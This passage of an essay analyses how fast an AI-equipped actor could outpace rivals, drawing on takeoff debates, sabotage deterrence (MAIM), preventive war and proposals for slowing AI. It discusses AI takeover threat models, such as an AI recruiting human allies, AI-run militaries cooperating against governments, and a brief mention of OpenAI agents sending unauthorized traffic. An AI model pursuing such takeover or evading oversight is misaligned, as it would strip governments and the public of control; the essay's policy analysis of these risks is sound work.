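An actor might also choose a goal it can reach mainly through software. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought argue that AI systems could improve AI algorithms, and the resulting better systems could improve them again, without waiting for new chips. Skeptics reply that experiments to test new algorithms need a great deal of computing power, which would then limit the pace of progress. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further over the next year. But outsiders can't check the analysis of various bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted it, as Mowshowitz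 (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Like someone writing a proof, an attacker breaking into a computer finds out quickly whether an attempt worked and doesn't need permission. Attackers already exploit some flaws within a day of learning about them.

Persuasion looks fast as well, since an organization can use a model to talk to millions of people at once. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, a short conversation with an AI model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted at least two months. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI could talk people into acting against their own interests, which has much worse consequences for them than changing an answer on a questionnaire. However quickly a campaign reaches people, it also takes time for them to vote, resign or change sides.

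### Slow adoption by ordinary firms

Business data mostly support the case for slow change. In US Census Bureau surveys, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from under 4 percent in September 2023 to about 9 percent in mid-2025, and it has grown since. Using AI doesn't necessarily change much. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in jobs that AI was likely to affect, and found in 2025 that those who used AI saved about 3 percent of their working time. They found no significant effect on pay or hours.

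These averages are a poor guide to what one determined actor could do. A typical firm adopts AI slowly because its managers have other priorities, its staff object, its records are disorganized and a mistake could lead to a lawsuit. A government fighting a war or a company racing to build superintelligence might overcome these obstacles. AI developers also have advantages that their customers can't buy. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that these companies use their AI with about 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does, and also have better models that they haven't released.

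Slow adoption would even increase the speed ratio if it mainly affected the rivals. A regulator that takes five years to approve an AI system for its own staff falls behind a company that installs one in a week. Slow organizations still have some protection where the fast one needs them as suppliers, customers or lenders, because it has to wait for them.

### Plausible speed ratios

The ranges below are rough judgments that compare an organization using the best AI of late 2026 as fully as it can with a similar one that barely uses AI. The two proofs support the first range, and METR's study of Anthropic supports the range for AI research. The others are based mostly on how much of the work is waiting.

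| Kind of action | What still takes time | Plausible speed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs, and software with thorough automatic tests | Planning by staff; final review | 30 to 150 |
| Finding software flaws and breaking into networks | Learning how the target's systems fit together | 5 to 100 |
| AI research | Experiments that need scarce chips | 1.5 to 3 |
| Changing public opinion | People's attention; fixed election dates | 1 to 5 |
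| Building factories, data centers or armies | Construction, deliveries and training | 1 to 2 |
| Passing laws, closing mergers and winning over partners | Waiting periods; other people's consent | 1 to 1.5 |

If rivals adopt the same AI, every ratio falls toward 1. The range for AI research could rise quickly if AI takes over most of the work, perhaps to the tenfold acceleration that Forethought expects for technology in general.

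Most plans combine several kinds of action, and the slow ones take up most of the time. Suppose a 24-month plan consists of eight months of software work that becomes 30 times faster, eight of construction that becomes 1.5 times faster and eight of negotiation that becomes 1.2 times faster. The plan would then take a little over 12 months. Its speed ratio of about 2 is well below the 30 for software work alone, but still above the break-even ratio of 1.2 for the hypothetical company cornering the supply of a component. An actor that could reach the same goal entirely through software would need about 24 days.

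## Forecasts of whether rivals could answer a much faster actor

An organization that uses the best AI could finish some plans much sooner than rivals that barely use AI, but most of its serious rivals will use AI too. So whether it could dominate them depends on how far the leading AI developer can pull ahead of the next one. No developer has yet left all the others far behind, so arguments about what would happen if one did are forecasts.

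### Bostrom's takeoff and Hanson's objection

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known forecast. He called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. He thought a slow takeoff was the least likely. According to the reading-group post *Superintelligence 6*, he reasoned that an AI's rate of improvement equals the effort put into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. Human researchers supply most of the effort at first. After a point he called the crossover, the AI supplies most of it, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next.

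Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, describes Bostrom's argument that a fast takeoff could give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. In the technological races he examined, including those for nuclear weapons and space rockets, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead. A project with a one-year lead would finish a week-long takeoff before its closest rival had begun, and it might then become the sole decision-maker for the world. The same lead would mean little in a takeoff that lasted thirty years.

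The same year, the economist Robin Hanson wrote on his blog Overcoming Bias that he could not see how one project would improve its software faster than everyone else combined. He thought intelligence consists of many separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it. Better tools for writing software would also help the project's competitors, and a project that kept its inventions secret would give up income it needed to grow. He compared Bostrom's picture to that of a medieval person who hears that industry is coming and imagines a lone blacksmith forging it as a weapon.

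Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimated in a guest contribution to Grace's post that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One reader replied that the team might need to beat only the world's armies, or could steal what others produced. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold gain would still leave the team smaller than those armies. He also thought a dominant company was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with stealing everyone else's.

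Larger budgets have since weakened this objection. A company that spends $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold gain to reach the same output. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, though much of that money covers later years. Hanson's forecast that software might take centuries to rival human abilities was also far too slow. His point about competitors has held up better, because the leading companies have stayed close together.

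### A three-month lead

Recent versions of Bostrom's argument start from those small gaps. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's analysis of pretraining loss, observes in *Could a company overpower nations?*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. She forecasts that if AI enormously accelerated AI research, a gap of a few months would mean a much larger gap in capability, so a company a few months ahead when AI matched human researchers might soon have AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's.

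Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him and calls this kind of view the dominance doctrine. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has discussed what would happen if AI could do a decade's research in a year, or even in a month. A three-month lead would then equal two and a half years of research at the old pace in the first case, and thirty years in the second.

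A constant lead in time produces a growing lead in capability only if progress keeps accelerating. If every developer's AI doubles in capability every 12 months, a leader that is three months ahead will always be about 1.2 times as capable as its rival. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, that ratio grows, even though the rival follows the same path three months behind.

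| Months since the leader started | Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 times |
| 18 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.4 times |
| 21 | 8 | 4 | 2 times |
| 22.5 | 16 | 5.7 | 2.8 times |
| 23.25 | 32 | 6.7 | 4.8 times |
| 23.6 | 64 | 7.3 | 8.7 times |

These numbers are invented, and no real technology can keep halving its doubling time forever. If the leader ran out of chips and stopped at 64, the rival would draw level three months later. The leader would have been at least four times as capable as the rival for about two and a half months. Even at the speeds plausible in late 2026, that would be long enough for the hypothetical 24-day plan that needs only software. It would be much too short for the year-long plan that also involves construction and negotiation.

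Writers disagree about how much a leader could do in such a short time. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018) argued that even a superintelligence would need experiments, factories, lawyers and permits, delays that would limit its overall speed under Amdahl's law. In the comments, a reader imagined self-replicating machines that extract uranium from seawater and supply a million nuclear missiles within days. Another reader replied that a single bomb would require processing 18 cubic kilometers of seawater. That reader's own assumptions give about 2 cubic kilometers, but a million bombs would still require processing about half the water in the Mediterranean, which others would notice.

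In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical cases that one project could come to dominate even if AI improved gradually. The Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires by a few hundred men often comes up in these debates. In the discussion of Grace's summary, a reader objected that local rebels had joined the Spaniards in large numbers. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find human allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions. Rivals could then see the fighting start and still respond to the wrong threat.

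### Rivals that keep pace

The leader's speed would matter much less if its rivals were nearly as fast, as they have been so far. Amadori and colleagues quote a 2023 Anthropic pitch to investors, which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. Those models now exist, and the gap Cotra observes is still only a few months. But this is weak reassurance, because in the table the leader is only 1.4 times as capable after 18 months, and nothing about the gap up to then shows that it is about to widen.

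Spies could help a rival keep up, but Bostrom thought that even a project that closely monitored the leader might need months to change its approach. One of Grace's readers objected that a government with access to the leader's code could just run it, which seems right if the government also has enough chips.

Cotra proposes making companies sell any model they use internally. In the numerical example, suppose the rival had as many chips as the leader and could use the leader's AI for its own research from month 21. Both would then improve at the same rate, and the leader's advantage would stay at two instead of growing to almost nine. A third party would have to verify that companies were not holding back better models.

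Cotra acknowledges that keeping several companies level also makes the race closer, which leaves less time to make AI safe. And equally fast AI systems protect people only if they serve different sides. If the systems running the American and Chinese militaries both had goals of their own, they might cooperate against both governments.

### Retaliation without a race

A state with missile submarines at sea can retaliate after an attack, so it doesn't have to keep pace with the leader. Some analysts fear that AI will eventually find submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defense. According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence's efforts to do either.

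Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are also unsure that a decisive strategic advantage is possible. The leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require several difficult technologies to work together. If the leader destroyed 95 percent of a rival's 1,000 warheads on the ground or at sea and shot down 90 percent of the rest, five would still reach their targets, which few governments would accept.

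But nuclear weapons would not stop a company from cornering one industry after another. Cotra expects people to depend more and more on AI to protect them from lesser threats, for example by patching software, detecting fraud and stopping drones. If one company's AI became much better than the rest, she warns, "We might be forced to rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude." A government in that position would have its standing responses ready, but they would run on software from the company it was trying to restrain.

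### Threatening sabotage

Rivals who expect to be too slow once a takeoff is well under way could try to stop it early. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that states deter each other from bidding for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that tries. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI.

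The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains why rivals would want to intervene against a state building superintelligence. The state could undermine its rivals' security if it controlled the superintelligence, and everyone's if it lost control. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, but MAIM relies on the threat of acting first, so the saboteur doesn't need forces that can survive the leader's attack.

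In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal against its critics. They point out that advanced AI needs data centers so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground, that most AI companies have lax security, and that states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. The most important red line would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. States would begin with mild sabotage and escalate, while discussing with each other where the lines are. Eventually they would inspect each other's data centers.

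People can already observe the vulnerabilities, but the claim that states would exploit them well enough to keep the peace is a forecast. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. Suppose an intelligence agency needs six weeks to confirm that a rival has crossed the red line, its government needs two weeks to decide, and its hackers need two more to act. Sabotage would then come after ten weeks, which is soon enough if the recursion takes a year but much too late if it takes a month. States could draw the line earlier, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, but they would then be attacking projects that are harder to distinguish from ordinary AI research.

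Six weeks may also be optimistic. Rendall and colleagues note that AI capabilities can't be counted the way analysts count planes or missiles, and that current methods of measuring them are imprecise. OpenAI's engineers took about two months to understand the unauthorized traffic from their agents, and foreign spies would usually know less. But the spies might be watching for this kind of thing, which OpenAI's engineers apparently were not.

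Critics also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argued that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Their argument holds in a simple calculation if the prize is big. Suppose a project costs 1 and success is worth 20. Trying is worthwhile unless rivals have at least a 95 percent chance of stopping it. If sabotage also brings penalties worth 10, such as attacks on other parts of the economy, a 63 percent chance is enough to deter the state. But harsher penalties make the victim more likely to hit back.

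Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't deter. A state that goes ahead anyway has to spend money protecting its project, which slows it down, and it reveals its intentions to everyone by refusing to negotiate.

According to *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, MAIM would never settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no state could do better by changing only its own strategy, and states would keep misjudging when to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think this kind of criticism really applies to the race to superintelligence, which would tempt states to attack early whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. They are probably right about the temptation, but a government with sabotage tools ready and a published red line is better able to act on a false alarm than one with neither.

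### Fear of being too late

A government with no confidence in sabotage might go to war instead. Powell's condition predicts this if the coming shift in power is large enough. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' AI.

Rendall and colleagues see reasons for doubt. Many policymakers still treat superintelligence as science fiction. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over work that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues add that American leaders risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that governments would probably take the danger more seriously if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. A race would also raise the stakes in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

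Rivals could attack the leader because they believe it will soon be able to dominate them, even if it has no such ability. Patell and Guest therefore ask how the United States, if it were the leader, could convince other countries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use AI to destroy their sovereignty.

Suppose that, in their model, the rival would lose 100 units of value if it were dominated and 20 if it fought a preventive war. It would then attack if it saw more than a 20 percent chance of domination. If it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States will get one, and a 90 percent chance that the Americans would then use it, the chance of domination is 22.5 percent, and it attacks. If the last estimate falls to 70 percent, the chance of domination is 17.5 percent, and it does not attack. If the rival were already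 certain that the United States would gain the advantage, the United States would have to bring that last estimate below 20 percent to prevent an attack, which would be far harder.

A promise of restraint alone would do little to reassure rivals, because a government that planned to dominate them would make the same promise and break it once nobody could punish it. In the model, a promise binds an aggressive leader only if the penalty for breaking it outweighs the gains from domination. Making a large sacrifice in advance doesn't prove good intentions either, because an aggressive leader has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack, and so would make the same sacrifice. Leaders may also be replaced, or change their minds once they have the power.

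Patell and Guest find it more promising to put something valuable where others can take it away. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If the United States attacked another state, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This resembles a two-person rule, but it still depends on reaction time, because the host would have to notice the attack and act before American forces reached the chips. A fast enough attacker might strike the victim and the host at the same time.

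They also discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. To reassure rivals, such weapons would have to make up a large part of the American arsenal, and rivals would need a way to check that nobody had tampered with them or built others. The software that detects an attack would also have to be hard to fool. A missile that switches itself off over certain territory would be easier to build, since it only has to detect its location.

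If rivals expect to catch up, these measures need to reassure them only until they do. In the numerical example, that would be three months after the leader's progress stopped.

### Letting machines decide

Rivals that can't slow the leader down or trust its promises may try to react faster by letting machines make decisions. A machine authorized to respond to an attack would have to interpret ambiguous evidence and choose a response, unlike an automatic trading halt, which has a simple trigger.

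Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. They worry that some governments will eventually let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several countries have promised to leave that decision to people, but a weaker state that was falling behind might be tempted to break such a promise. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet Dead Hand as an imperfect precedent, because it still relied on officers in a bunker.

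They describe several ways that delegation could cause an accidental war. AI systems might overlook things that people grasp intuitively. An opponent could deliberately mislead them, as researchers have often done with today's models. Officials under pressure might trust a machine's judgment more than it deserved. A cyberattack could also disable one side's forces without its knowledge, so that both sides entered a confrontation expecting to win.

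There is also a case for delegation. Machines don't panic, and Rendall and colleagues allow that AI might make more rational decisions than people. Kenneth Payne once argued that a machine in the Cuban missile crisis might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided, but in his 2026 simulations, leading models reasoned about nuclear crises in sophisticated ways. Still, it is hard to know how such a system would behave in a real emergency. Suppose a warning system produces one convincing false alarm every ten years, and officers recognize 99 out of 100 of them. There would be a mistaken launch about once in a thousand years. A machine that replaced the officers would have to be just as reliable, and nobody could confirm that without centuries of real alarms.

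Rendall and colleagues also fear that people will lose control of AI altogether. If a government let AI make its crisis decisions because its officials were too slow, those officials might also be too slow to take back control.

### Attempts to keep enough time

The other option is to slow AI development until people can keep up with it. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the industry must improve its most capable models more slowly. Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right, though the details needed work. Amodei also wrote that democracies could slow down only so far because they felt they had to stay ahead of China.

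Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI companies publish two numbers for each new generation of models. One is the time from the start of training until the model was ready for release. The other is how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review whose contents were fixed beforehand. Each company would also announce which checks it must finish before taking the next major step.

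Suppose a company builds a new generation every four months, and one team of reviewers needs six months to review each one. After two years, the company has built six generations and the reviewers have finished reviewing three. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unfinished work "review debt". If the company had to wait for each review before starting the next generation, it would produce one every ten months.

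They don't claim that checking must always take less time than building, and they warn that the length of a review is not a reliable sign of its quality. Companies could also cheat by starting the first clock late, so an independent supervisor should eventually run both clocks. A company can publish the numbers without waiting for its competitors, but publishing them would not in itself slow anyone down. The main benefit would be that outsiders could see whether they were running out of time to react, instead of having to guess as they do now.

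Two months later, on November 30, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman went further and proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, but a company could pass each one only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

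On December 4, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures for that measure and offered to collaborate, but he criticized it as a basis for limits. He argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. The third problem would be serious because a company that had reached the limit could make its model more capable in later stages of training without improving its text prediction. Its rivals would then be reassured by the measure while the gap between them widened.

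An agreement among companies would also need government backing, if only because a company that refused to join could overtake the rest. On November 30, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said in a statement from his office that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

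Prompt disclosure of incidents would help other governments detect trouble sooner, and independent checks would help them decide whether it was real. But the compact is still only a proposal, and governments would also have to agree on what to do when a check failed. European governments took eleven years to double the notice they give of large military exercises. If AI research accelerates as Cotra forecasts, governments may not have that long to reach agreement.
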